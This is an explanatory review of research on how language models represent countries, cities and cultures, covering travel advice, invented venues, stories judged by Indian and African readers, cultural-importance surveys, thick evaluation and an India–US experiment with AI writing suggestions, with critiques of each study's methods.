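Rare words do not make travel advice useful. If a model invents a chapel with an unusual name, its response gains both a rare word and a place name. Bhagat and colleagues tried to check the places by measuring their distance from the town in the prompt, but gave up because some names cover huge areas, such as the Himalayas, and others belong to several places. An honest statement that the model has no information would probably score badly, even though it may help a traveller more than a confident list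 of unchecked attractions. GPT-4 and Mixtral declined in this way more often for poorer countries, while the Llama 3 models did not systematically decline requests.

### National wealth and training data

Bhagat and colleagues compared each country's averages with its GDP per capita and with the number of times its name occurs in The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. These are the ranges of the correlations across the five models:

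| Measure | With GDP per capita | With mentions in The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Travel advice: uniqueness | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.45 to 0.53 |
| Travel advice: place names | 0.12 to 0.42 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Travel advice: type-token ratio | −0.26 to −0.08 | −0.05 to 0.09 |
| Stories: uniqueness | 0.08 to 0.28 | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| Stories: place names | 0.35 to 0.49 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Stories: type-token ratio | 0.14 to 0.52 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
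| Stories: hardship | −0.54 to −0.38 | −0.20 to −0.13 |
| Stories: sadness | −0.45 to −0.28 | −0.17 to −0.10 |

For every model and both tasks, uniqueness correlates more strongly with how often a country is mentioned than with its wealth. This fits the high scores for India, which is poor per person but appears in a great deal of English text. Hardship correlates much more strongly with wealth than with mentions. A shortage of text about poor countries might therefore explain why advice about them is generic, but it is a much weaker explanation for why stories set in them contain more hardship.

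These correlations do not establish a cause. Countries that writers mention often may also have more tourists, more residents online or more English speakers, and the study did not separate these influences. The Pile is also only a stand-in for the models' training data, which their developers have not fully published. A count of country names is a poor measure of how much text covers a particular town, and some country names, such as Jordan and Turkey, have other meanings.

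Contrary to the general pattern, vocabulary in travel advice was more varied for poorer countries, and the correlation was significant for every model except Mistral 7B. In stories, vocabulary was more varied for richer countries. The travel result is compatible with the uniqueness scores, because the type-token ratio measures repetition within a text, while uniqueness compares a text with others. Advice about a small town in Niger could use many different words, all of which also appear in advice about other towns. The ratio would also tend to be lower for rich countries if the models wrote more about places there, even if the advice was no worse.

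Larger models did no better. For Llama 3, the correlation between GDP and place names in travel advice was 0.12 for the small version and 0.42 for the large one, while the correlations for hardship were nearly the same for both. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, however, and newer ones differ from them in more than size. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence of regional gaps in newer models. It tested five models from 2025 on reconstructing people's routes, and all of them scored lowest in Africa. GPT-4.1 scored 33.1 there and 67.4 in North America, but it did best in South Asia, with 81.1, so the gaps do not simply follow wealth. The test measured geographical reasoning, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model gives poor travel recommendations.

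### Is more hardship bias or realism?

One defense of the models is that life is harder in poor countries. Hardship appeared most often in stories about Somalia, Niger, South Sudan and Afghanistan, where poverty is widespread and most people have lived through armed conflict or its effects. A collection of stories about families in South Sudan that never mentioned difficulty would be misleading, and some readers there might find it insulting. About 99% of all the stories in the study also expressed some joy.

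However, the prompts asked for stories about teachers, gardeners and couples, and did not mention difficulties. People in poor countries also fall in love, quarrel with their neighbours and worry about exams. If stories about them repeatedly focus on hardship, readers elsewhere may come to see it as the main fact about their lives. There is also evidence that models rate poorer places lower on qualities where realism does not justify the difference. CADE's *Oxford Internet Institute study finds ChatGPT reinforces global inequalities* reports that researchers analysed more than 20 million queries in which ChatGPT compared places on attributes such as intelligence, safety and happiness, and found that ChatGPT favoured wealthier regions.

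The percentages alone can't show whether the models write a realistic amount of hardship, because there is no benchmark to compare them with. One could ask people in each country to write stories from the same prompts and label them in the same way. If 47% of their stories also contained hardship, the models' figure would look realistic. Bhagat and colleagues didn't make this comparison, and their labels came from GPT-4, which had also written some of the stories. They cite research in which human evaluators often preferred GPT-4's emotion labels to labels from human annotators. But a model may count walking to a well as hardship when the person who does it every day would call it a chore. The difference between regions is probably partly realistic, but nobody has shown that the size of the difference is realistic.

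### Erasure by simplification

In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea of erasure from media studies. They distinguish omission, where a culture does not appear, from simplification, where it appears only one-dimensionally. An example is what the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie calls a "single story", such as Western accounts of Africa as a place of poverty and darkness.

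To study simplification, they asked PaLM, a Google model from 2022, to describe 50 cities, using five prompts and collecting ten answers per prompt for each city, 2,500 in total. Three raters marked the themes in each description, such as culture, economy and history. Of the ten cities that scored highest for culture, eight were in the West, while nine of the ten that scored lowest were in Africa or Asia. For the economy, seven of the top ten were in Africa or Asia. About half of the 50 cities were in Africa or Asia, so the results for culture are further from an even split than those for the economy.

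The raters found culture in 21.4% of the descriptions of African cities and the economy in 20.0%. The economy's share was higher than for cities on any other continent, while culture's was lower than in Europe, North America and Latin America. The culture figure is especially low because one of the five prompts asked directly about the city's culture, so that prompt alone should have put culture in a fifth of the descriptions.

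Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that their raters, 11 professional annotators recruited in India, may not have known enough to judge such a wide range of places. Themes are also a coarse measure, because a paragraph about Lagos as a commercial centre and one about its poverty both count as economic, though they give very different impressions of the city.

### Which destinations models recommend

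To study omission, Qadri and colleagues gave PaLM 2 prompts such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" The prompts covered seven interests, including museums, history and a spiritual journey. The team tested the model in four setups (two kinds of educational assistant, an informational chatbot and no special instructions) and collected 280 answers, many of which named several cities.

Cities in Southern Europe appeared in 48.9% of the answers, those in Western Europe in 41.1% and those in Eastern Asia in 40.7%. No answer named a city in Western, Eastern or Central Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands. Even regions that appeared often could have little variety. London was the only city named in Northern Europe, and Paris accounted for 94% of the mentions of Western Europe. Southern Asia appeared in 8.9% of the answers, mostly when the request was for a spiritual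 journey.

Any short list of cities has to leave out nearly all of them, so the absence of whole regions from 280 answers about seven different interests is stronger evidence than an omission from any one answer. Wealth doesn't fully explain the pattern, since Australia and New Zealand appeared in only 2.9% of the answers, the same share as Northern Africa. It is also unclear what distribution would be fair. Matching population would mean recommending Lagos and Dhaka to art lovers much more often, while matching existing tourism would repeat its inequalities.

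Later tests of chatbots found a wider range of destinations but a similar concentration on the most popular ones. In *Destination (Un)Known*, Andreev, Kosmas and colleagues (2025) used ordinary browser sessions to ask ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 for recommendations for 216 invented travellers, who differed in country, age, gender and interests. Exactly half of the cities that ChatGPT recommended, and 57.9% of DeepSeek's, were outside a list of the world's top 100 city destinations. Yet when the prompt gave no interest, ChatGPT recommended Japan 192 times for the 216 travellers.

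The interest named in the prompt also affected which parts of Africa appeared. ChatGPT's ten most frequent countries for wildlife included Botswana, Kenya and South Africa, while the only African countries in its top ten for cultural heritage were Morocco and Egypt. DeepSeek did not show this pattern, but its lists suggest an error in sorting the answers, because Canada came first for cultural heritage and no African country was in the top ten for wildlife.

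Andreev and colleagues also counted tourism clichés, such as "hidden gem" and "paradise", from a list of 150. ChatGPT averaged 0.86 per recommendation and DeepSeek 0.89. The researchers infer that almost every recommendation contained a cliché, but the averages don't show this, since some recommendations may have contained several and others none.

Language models also concentrate their recommendations on certain places within rich countries. *Unequal Opportunities* (2025) examined which US cities and towns models recommend for tourism, relocation and starting a business, and reported consistent demographic biases that could help places already doing well.

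### Whether the recommended places exist

The largest check of this kind covers restaurants in the United States. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Each prompt described one of 320 invented users and asked for exactly ten names. They then used a program to search a 2024 database for a nearby venue with a very similar name. On average, 31.1% of the distinct names a model gave for a neighbourhood had no match.

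Unmatched names were more common in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors and fewer Yelp reviews. But neighbourhoods with higher household incomes had slightly more unmatched names once the researchers controlled for other characteristics. Within these cities, as with uniqueness across countries, how much attention a place gets and how much is written about it seem to matter more than its wealth.

Newer models improved modestly. The rate fell from 35.2% for GPT-4o mini to 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna, and from 31.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 23.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Web search lowered GPT-6 Luna's rate significantly in only two of the five cities.

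In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) tested the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity through their developer APIs, all with web search. The prompts came from invented visitors, such as a remote worker looking for a café. Pitenin compared 2,208 answers with a list of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in Canggu and Ubud, two popular tourist areas in Bali. Only one name, accounting for 0.08% of all mentions, was probably invented. Another 93 mentions were of venues that had closed permanently.

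Much of the contrast comes from what each study counts as an error. Chen and colleagues treat every unmatched name as a hallucination. In Bali, 19.7% of mentions also had no match at first, but web checks showed that over a third of these were real venues under a nickname, former name or different spelling. That left 12.1% of all mentions unresolved, so the share of invented venues could be higher than 0.08%. The American figure probably overstates invention, and it counts each name once, however many users received it. The prompts also differed, and asking for exactly ten names encourages a model to fill the list. Visitors write far more in English about Ubud than about most towns of its size, so the low figure for Bali may not apply to places with few tourists.

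Two OECD incident records describe AI travel errors in less familiar places. *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru* (2025) concerns travellers whom AI tools directed to a "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* (2026) reports that thousands of people travelled to Jurilovca after ChatGPT and other systems confirmed a local festival that nobody had organised that year. The Romanian error resembles the closed cafés in Bali more than the invented canyon, because the systems seem to have relied on outdated information. Such records show that these errors have real consequences for travellers, but not how often they occur.

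Models may find it harder to use geographical knowledge when listing places than to recognise a false name. In *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models multiple-choice questions that asked them to pick a real place over an invented one or choose "None of the other options". The models rejected the real place more often, relative to accepting the invented one, than the researchers had expected. A model that rejects unfamiliar names in a quiz may still supply ten names when prompted for ten. However, no study here gave the same models both tasks for the same places.

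A list of real places can also make a poor itinerary. *TripTailor* (2025), a test of travel planning, found that consecutive stops in models' plans were on average over 17 kilometres apart, compared with 7.3 kilometres in real travel plans.

### The traveller's identity

Advice about one place can also depend on who asks. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Journey Matters?*, asked three open models to plan trips to New York, Chicago, Miami and Los Angeles, varying the traveller's ethnicity and gender. A program could predict both from the recommendations more accurately than by chance. Some of the words most useful for this prediction reflected stereotypes, and others were hallucinations. Hallucinations were more common in advice for minority groups.

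Chen and colleagues found that models recommended more expensive restaurants to tourists than to local residents with the same income. Richer users also received more expensive suggestions, which might reflect what they could afford. But when the researchers stated the same generous budget for everyone, the typical bill at the restaurants suggested to the richest users was still $13.30 higher than for the poorest, so the models were also relying on assumptions about taste.

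### Real places that models leave out

Giving a model a list of real venues nearly eliminates invented names, but the model still leaves many venues out. When Chen and colleagues supplied 100 restaurants per neighbourhood and asked for ten, the models invented almost no names. But on average, a model never chose 41.5% of the restaurants for any of the 320 users, whereas random choices would almost certainly have included every restaurant at least once. The five models also tended to omit the same restaurants. All five omitted 18.8% of them, compared with the 2% expected if their omissions were unrelated.

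There is little sign that the models left restaurants out because of poor quality, which would have been a good reason to omit them. The number of Yelp reviews predicted a recommendation about 14 times as strongly as the average rating did. Pitenin found a similar pattern in Bali, where the four systems never recommended 85.6% of the venues. Venues with many reviews or their own website were more likely to appear, while a higher rating made no detectable difference. Among venues that did appear, those with higher ratings were more likely to come first. The study's funder, Norly, sells tools for making businesses more visible to AI systems and so has an interest in such findings, though the analysis plan was published before the main data collection.

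Famous attractions can crowd out others in the same way. Pitenin cites Spennemann (2026), in which a model repeatedly recommended about five of Germany's roughly 2,000 Christmas markets. The Bali venue list came from Google and missed many very small warungs, Indonesia's family-run eating places. None of the four systems recommended any of these missing warungs, so the 85.6% figure understates how much of the local food the systems left out.

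## Stories and answers judged by people from the culture

Automatic counts of culturally specific items can show that a text contains local details, but not whether those details belong together. In a story set in Trivandrum, the capital of the Indian state of Kerala, a model sent its main character to the local temple to meet the priest, Father Thomas. An automatic count would include the temple, and the name also suits Kerala, which has a large Christian community, but a priest called Father Thomas would work in a church.

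Fact-checking software catches only some of these mistakes. *JuICE* (2026) is a dataset of errors that native speakers found or confirmed in long AI-written answers about life in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. In one answer, a model wrote that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. An automatic check passed the answer because it agreed with the documented fact that Korean garlic bread is often sweet. Korean annotators marked the sentence as wrong because these desserts don't exist in Korea. When the researchers checked individual claims against Wikipedia, the results matched the confirmed errors with an F1 score of only 0.20. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a check misses errors or raises false alarms.

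Some cultural errors involve no false claim. A character in Bangladesh might visit a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. A story might present jasmine as the pleasant smell of an Indonesian city, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. People who have lived in a place notice these errors even if they could not have stated a rule against them beforehand.

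### Seven kinds of misrepresentation

Before counting errors in stories about India, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, asked Indian readers what kinds of errors there were. (Kirti Bhagat also led the earlier study of travel advice.) They held three focus groups of three people each and surveyed 15 more people individually, recruiting everyone through one academic institution. GPT-4 wrote English stories about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in each participant's home region. Participants highlighted whatever seemed wrong and explained why. Two of the researchers and an outside colleague coded the comments, and the team grouped the 18 resulting codes into seven categories:

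| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wrong account of an object, custom or belief | Khakhra, a ready-to-eat Gujarati snack, appears as a freshly cooked breakfast |
| Unlikely scenario | Events that are possible but implausible in that culture | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for a single wedding |
| Cliché | Stereotypes, exaggeration and romanticised tropes | Every South Indian household makes filter coffee |
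| Oversimplification | Vague or general terms in place of local ones | A Kolkata wedding has "rangoli", where Bengalis would say "alpana" |
| Factual error | Wrong information that anyone could look up | A character visits a market in Guntur that does not exist |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | Wrong spelling, grammar or mixing of languages | The narrator calls an aunt "Phuphaji", which means a father's sister's husband |
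| Logical error | Contradictions and implausible reasoning | The priest at a temple is Father Thomas |

A story can combine authentic details in a way that seems wrong to people from the culture. In one story for Amritsar, a single meal included both rajma chawal (kidney beans with rice) and sarson ka saag (mustard greens). Both are typical Punjabi dishes, but a participant from the region said that people don't usually eat them together. Another participant said of such stories, "I would say the writer is not from India".

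The categories overlap. The Father Thomas example counts as a logical error, but a reader needs some knowledge of Indian religions to notice it, so it could also count as a cultural inaccuracy. The participants were about 24 years old on average, and older readers might have noticed other faults.

### What 108 annotators marked

For the main study, the team hired 108 annotators from 71 Indian cities, towns and villages through AI4Bharat, a research lab at IIT Madras. All were native speakers of the Indian language they judged. Six models wrote stories of about 1,000 words in English and 13 Indian languages. Twelve prompts covered Hofstede's four layers of culture, from symbols (a visit to a local market) to values (a young person torn between a traditional value and a personal desire). Each prompt named the annotator's own city, town or village.

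Each annotator read five stories, 540 in total. They highlighted faulty passages, chose a category for each and wrote a comment, then rated how relatable the story was from 1 to 5. They marked 2,925 passages, an average of 5.42 per story or about one for every five sentences. They marked at least one passage in 88% of the stories, the figure that *Which India Survives Translation?* cites. The average relatability rating was 3.25. Stories with more marks tended to get lower ratings, but the rank correlation was only −0.27, so the marks capture just part of what makes a story relatable.

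Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil, which the study classes as mid-resource languages because a moderate amount of training text is available, had 56% more marks than stories in English. Stories in nine low-resource languages, including Telugu, Odia and Urdu, had about four times as many as those in English. Linguistic errors increased the most, but cultural inaccuracies, the most common category in English at 0.8 per story, fell to 0.7 in mid-resource languages and 0.4 in low-resource ones.

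Bhagat and colleagues attribute this fall to the stories having fewer culturally specific items, which gave the models fewer chances to be wrong. But the median story in a low-resource language had only 11 fewer items than the median English one, and stories contained about 69 on average. That difference is unlikely to explain why cultural inaccuracies halved. *JuICE* suggests another possible reason. Its Bengali answers also contained many language errors and a relatively low share of subtle cultural ones, and the researchers suspect that obvious mistakes distract annotators from subtler problems. If that happened in India too, Bhagat and colleagues' study underestimates cultural errors in the languages where the models wrote worst.

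Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had a median of one more marked error than stories set in cities of a million or more. The only exception was Aya, a model designed to be multilingual and multicultural. Cultural inaccuracies and factual errors increased the most, while logical errors did not change consistently. The extra errors therefore seem to concern knowledge of small towns rather than storytelling in general. However, models could answer many of the quiz questions that the team made from the marked passages.

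Most cultural inaccuracies were about social practices, and factual errors tended to be about geography. Mistakes about food were also common. In one story, someone kneads dough for dosa, which is made from batter.

### Generic stories and wrong ones

To see how much cultural content the stories had in the first place, Bhagat and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to list the culturally specific items in each story and in each marked passage. These are the averages for the six models:

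| Model | Marks per story | Items per story | Items per sentence | Share of items wrong | Relatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 2.1 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 2.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 1.1 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 1.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 1.8 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 1.8 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

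Llama 3.3 does best on marks per story, but a model can improve on that measure by writing less about the culture. For example, a story in which a boy eats a traditional meal and goes to a festival contains almost nothing a reader could correct.

It is fairer to compare the number of wrong items in a typical story, which was about 3.9 for both Llama (8.6% of 45.7 items) and Gemini (4.5% of 87.1). Gemini's stories also had about 83 items that nobody marked as wrong, compared with about 42 in Llama's. The annotators found Gemini's stories clearly more relatable.

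Bhagat and colleagues conclude that some models, like Llama, leave the culture out, while others, like Qwen and Aya, include it but get it wrong. The table supports only part of this. Llama used as many items per sentence as Gemini, so its sentences were no more generic. Its low total seems to come mainly from writing shorter stories. Dividing items per story by items per sentence suggests that Llama's stories had about 22 sentences and Gemini's about 41, although the prompt asked every model for 1,000 words. Gemma, with 1.1 items per sentence, better fits the description of a model that leaves the culture out.

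Gemini included the most cultural items and got the smallest share of them wrong, so more detail doesn't have to mean more mistakes. The trade-off between detail and accuracy applies mainly to weaker models. However, a model could lower its share of wrong items by adding safe, obvious items such as temples and saris, which would make the story more clichéd.

### How much the 88% figure can tell us

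Annotators were told to mark anything that seemed "weird or out-of-place", and that not everything they marked had to be an error. Fiction is full of unlikely events, so even a good story could easily receive a mark. People looking for faults also find more of them than people reading for pleasure. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, gave a more balanced task to 19 people from five African communities (Hausa, Kikuyu, Luo, AmaXhosa and Xichangana). They read 199 illustrated stories about living with diabetes and highlighted both details that felt connected to their culture and details that did not. Of the 9,386 text passages they highlighted, they labelled 86% as connected. The stories and models differed from those in India, so this doesn't mean that the models wrote better about Africa. But it suggests that a study that records only faults makes stories seem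 worse than their readers may have found them.

In the Indian study, 108 annotators read five stories each, which accounts for all 540 stories. This implies that only one person read each story, so there was no way to measure how much annotators agreed. The number of marks also varied widely between stories. The average was 5.42, and purely random variation would leave fewer than 1% of stories unmarked, but 12% had no marks. Differences between languages and models explain some of this variation, and differences in how strict the annotators were may explain some of the rest.

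A second reader can also catch a first reader's mistakes. In the early surveys and focus groups, one participant objected to a camel ride into the desert at the edge of Jodhpur, saying there is no desert there, though reference works usually place the city at the edge of the Thar Desert. The *JuICE* researchers had two native speakers read every answer and kept an error only if all the human validators agreed. After this check, an average of 2.26 errors found by human annotators remained per answer. This figure isn't directly comparable with 5.42, partly because the researchers had removed grammatical errors from the answers beforehand.

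There was no comparison with stories by human writers either. An author from Delhi describing a small town in Odisha in 1,000 words might also make mistakes. *JuICE* offers a partial baseline because it includes the United States. English answers about the United States averaged 4.4 confirmed errors, compared with 5.4 for Bangladesh, 6.0 for Indonesia and 6.7 for South Korea. These counts include errors first noticed by either a person or an AI tool.

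The 88% includes stories whose only faults were linguistic or logical, so it doesn't measure how many stories misrepresented Indian culture. The English stories, where language errors were less of a problem, averaged fewer than one mark each for cultural inaccuracies, not counting separate marks for clichés, unlikely scenarios and oversimplifications.

Finally, the prompts were short, giving the place and a plot outline but nothing about the character's religion, class or family. Some also encouraged a display of customs, such as one about a tourist who learns a family's unfamiliar traditions. Bhagat and colleagues accept that richer prompts might change the results. Ochieng and colleagues used much richer ones, with up to 28 details about the main character and sometimes web search results, but the stories still had faults. Readers from three communities in Kenya and South Africa separately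 objected to the appearance of sadza, a Zimbabwean food, in stories. One story for AmaXhosa readers described umxhentso, a traditional dance, as something to eat.

### What people consider important

Highlighting works badly for things that a story leaves out. Some of the African stories contained nothing obviously wrong, but one AmaXhosa participant said of such a story that "anybody from any culture could narrate" it. To judge omissions, researchers need to know what people expected to find. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that asked people which "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" they considered most important in their own culture. The answers came from Brazil, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico and South Korea.

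The answers were often only a few words long. An AI model sorted them into 11 facets of culture, such as cuisine, religious rituals and important figures, plus a label for anything else. For example, it put "Colosseum, Vesuvius" under architecture and physical spaces. For each country, the researchers calculated the share of labels in each facet. This list of shares is the country's Cultural Importance Vector.

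Architecture and physical spaces received 45% of the labels on average, and social practices and customs received 14%. No other facet averaged much more than 7%. Architecture's share ranged from 32% in Brazil to 56% in Japan. Cuisine reached 14% in France, communication 14% in South Korea and religious rituals 10% in India.

The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku 85 versions of requests such as "Tell me everything you know about Italy" to get comparable figures for models. They collected five answers to each version, or 425 per country and model, and then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to list the facets mentioned in each answer. A facet's share is the number of answers that mention it, divided by the total number of mentions of all facets.

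The models gave different aspects of culture much more even emphasis than people did, which the researchers call an encyclopedic style. The researchers report especially poor matches for performance and art, cuisine, and values and beliefs. GPT-4o and Claude matched local people's priorities less well in countries culturally further from the United States, but Gemini showed no such trend. GPT-4o was the closest match of the three models in France, Italy and Mexico, and Gemini was the closest in the other six countries.

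Part of the difference between people and models comes from the method. An answer that mentions the Colosseum ten times counts as one mention of architecture, as does an answer that names it once. Even if every answer mentioned architecture, its share could reach 45% only if the average answer mentioned no more than about two facets (1/0.45 = 2.2). A model that follows an instruction to tell the user everything will mention more than that. The labelling instructions for the survey answers specified a single category per answer, although the paper's examples have several.

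The researchers also found that the three models' errors correlated at about 0.97, and they conclude that the models share a bias from their training data. A simplified example with three facets and two models shows why this doesn't follow:

| Facet | People | Model A | Model B | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 60% | 36% | 31% | −24 | −29 |
| Cuisine | 30% | 33% | 33% | +3 | +3 |
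| Values | 10% | 31% | 36% | +21 | +26 |

The two models rank the facets in opposite orders, yet their errors have a correlation above 0.99. Both errors come from subtracting the same human figures, which vary far more than the models' figures do. The errors of any models that cover the facets fairly evenly would correlate this strongly, whether or not the models share a bias.

MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues also argue that models describe countries as a tourist would and neglect the norms that matter to residents. Their own survey fits this claim poorly, because residents named buildings and places about three times as often as customs and nearly seven times as often as values. The question mentions artifacts first, which may have encouraged such answers. People may also name a landmark in a quick survey without wanting an explanation of their country to focus on it. The approach lets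 residents decide what matters, but the test would be fairer if people and models had the same task and wrote answers of similar length.

### The case for thick evaluation

A few words in a survey box can't convey why something matters or when it would look out of place. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, argue for methods that let people explain this. They borrow the anthropological distinction between thin and thick description. A thin evaluation compares an output with observable facts, while a thick one asks what it means to the people it depicts. They held workshops with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, who discussed AI-generated images based on prompts they had written themselves. The participants' judgements fell along five dimensions:

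- incorrectness, or whether a physical thing looks right, such as Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower
- missingness, the absence of things people expect (one participant said that the images never showed beaches, although Sri Lanka is an island)
- specificity, or whether a detail belongs to the particular group, since a Marathi sari differs from a northern one
- coherence, or whether the elements fit together (nobody goes boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, as one image showed)
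- connotation, meaning what an image suggests, such as beards on every Pakistani man, which participants connected with Western stereotypes.

Only incorrectness suits ordinary scoring, because the Lotus Tower has one correct shape. Judging the other dimensions requires social knowledge that people often struggle to put into words. Several participants could only say that an image had the wrong "vibe". If researchers write the scoring categories alone, judges can't report problems that the categories leave out. Qadri and colleagues therefore want communities to help define the criteria and judges to discuss their reasons with one another. They would keep thin methods for questions with a clear answer.

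Their study concerned images, and they leave open how the approach should change for text. *JuICE* adapted the five dimensions to written answers. An AI model categorized the errors that people found, and it agreed with human classifiers about as well as they agreed with each other. It classed 46.5% of the errors as thick, meaning they involved problems such as connotation, missing context or unsuitable tone. A check limited to facts and grammar would probably miss many of these.

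Qadri and colleagues concede that thick evaluation takes time and investment, and that its results are hard to scale up or generalise. To evaluate 199 stories, Ochieng and colleagues gave participants a week of practice and held about 30 hours of group discussions, in addition to the individual annotation. Annotators' pay need not be the main expense. The Indian study paid 1,000 rupees for two hours' work, or 108,000 rupees in all, a little over 1,000 US dollars. Finding and training suitable people in 71 places is harder than paying them, and the results apply to models that their developers may soon replace. AI judges would be much cheaper, but they have so far been unreliable on subtle cultural errors.

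People from the same culture also disagree about the stories. Ochieng and colleagues had participants score each story from 0 to 100 and measured agreement with a coefficient for which 1 is perfect. It was 0.81 for the Hausa participants, between 0.60 and 0.63 for three other communities, and 0.33 for the Xichangana participants in Mozambique. The last figure exaggerates the disagreement, because the Xichangana participants all thought the stories were poor (their average score was 24.5), which left little variation between stories for them to agree about. Language may also affect agreement. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), raters agreed less about stories in English than about stories in their own languages, perhaps because they had different expectations of English style.

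Discussion can resolve a disagreement when one person lacks information. In the Pakistani workshop, a participant described how people in Skardu celebrate Nauroz, the spring new year, with contests in which they try to break each other's eggs. Another had never heard of Nauroz celebrations in Lahore or Karachi. It is less clear whether discussion can help when people want different things. Looking at images of Pakistani women in traditional clothes, one participant thought the images should represent the wider culture rather than "a small minority of women". Another objected that every picture showed the same culture, and suggested that one in four could show a woman from "a modern society". Averaging their scores would not show what they disagreed about.

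## Experiments with people who write with AI suggestions

A chatbot asked for a story writes the whole text, but a person using a writing assistant writes some of it and can ignore any suggestion that doesn't fit. A model's cultural default therefore affects the text only as far as the writer accepts the model's suggestions. Measuring this effect requires an experiment with human writers, including a comparison group who write without help.

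Built-in autocomplete, such as Gmail's, also gives people less control than a chatbot does. A chatbot user can write "I live in India", but an autocomplete user can only accept a suggestion or keep typing. The model has to infer the user's culture from the text already on the page, so it has no cues when the page is blank.

### The India–US experiment

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment with 60 Indians and 58 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All of them had lived in one country since birth. The researchers randomly assigned people from each country to write with suggestions (36 Indians and 29 Americans) or without them (24 Indians and 29 Americans).

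Everyone wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words, one for each layer of Hofstede's onion:

- symbols: their favourite food and why they like it
- heroes: their favourite celebrity or public figure
- rituals: their favourite festival or holiday and how they celebrate it
- values: an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

In the assisted groups, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words whenever the writer paused for a tenth of a second, and the writer could accept them with the Tab key. The model's instructions included the topic but not the writer's country. In a preliminary check, adding "Give American suggestions" made little difference, because the model already defaulted to Western suggestions. It switched to Indian ones only when the text so far gave an Indian context. For the Indian participants, the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was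 always Christmas.

### Who gained more from the suggestions

Participants saw 12,015 suggestions and accepted 1,476 of them, or 12%. Even so, the model supplied about half of the final text:

| Average per text | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of characters from the model | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Writing time without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Writing time with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
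| Reduction in time | 35% | 30% |

These figures don't support the paper's claim that Americans benefited more. Suggestions saved Indians about 99 seconds per text and Americans about 71, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups also wrote more words per second with suggestions, and this effect was slightly larger for Indians.

The claim rests on another measure, productivity per suggestion, which is words per second divided by the number of accepted suggestions. In texts with up to seven accepted suggestions, it was significantly lower for Indians. But two people who both write 0.4 words per second would score 0.2 and 0.1 if one accepted two suggestions and the other accepted four. The measure also doesn't include how fast people write without AI, so it doesn't show how much the suggestions sped them up. Because Indians accepted more suggestions, they would probably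 have scored lower even if the suggestions had helped both groups equally.

Agarwal and colleagues also argue that Indians had to do more work to correct unsuitable suggestions. Indians changed at least one suggestion in 63.5% of their texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans. To test the difference, the researchers drew 100 random samples of texts from each country, calculated the percentage in each sample and ran a t-test on the two sets of 100 percentages. This is a mistake, because drawing more samples adds no new data but can make even a trivial difference significant. The standard deviations of the percentages, 4.2 and 4.8 points, already show the uncertainty and imply a standard error of about 6.4 points for the difference. The observed difference was 4.1 points, so it is weak evidence that Indians corrected more.

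Some evidence from published research suggests that AI writing assistance may help people outside English-speaking countries. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) reports that scientists whose use of AI-generated text grew most tended to publish slightly more papers after ChatGPT's release. The productivity gap between English-speaking and other countries was also narrower among scientists who adopted AI more. The findings are correlations, and these scientists may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

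### Towards Americans or towards the model?

To measure homogenisation, Agarwal and colleagues compared every Indian text on a topic with every American text on the same topic. Average cosine similarity was 0.48 when neither group had suggestions and 0.54 when both did. Similarity within each country also rose, but by less.

The researchers' t-test treated each pair of texts as independent, but the 6,960 pairs across the two conditions came from only 118 people. Each assisted Indian text appears in 29 pairs, so one person with an unusual style changes 29 values per topic. The p-value, below 0.001, is therefore too small, and resampling people instead of pairs would have given a fairer one. The increase in similarity is probably real, because the two groups' texts are almost bound to become more alike when one program writes about half the text in both.

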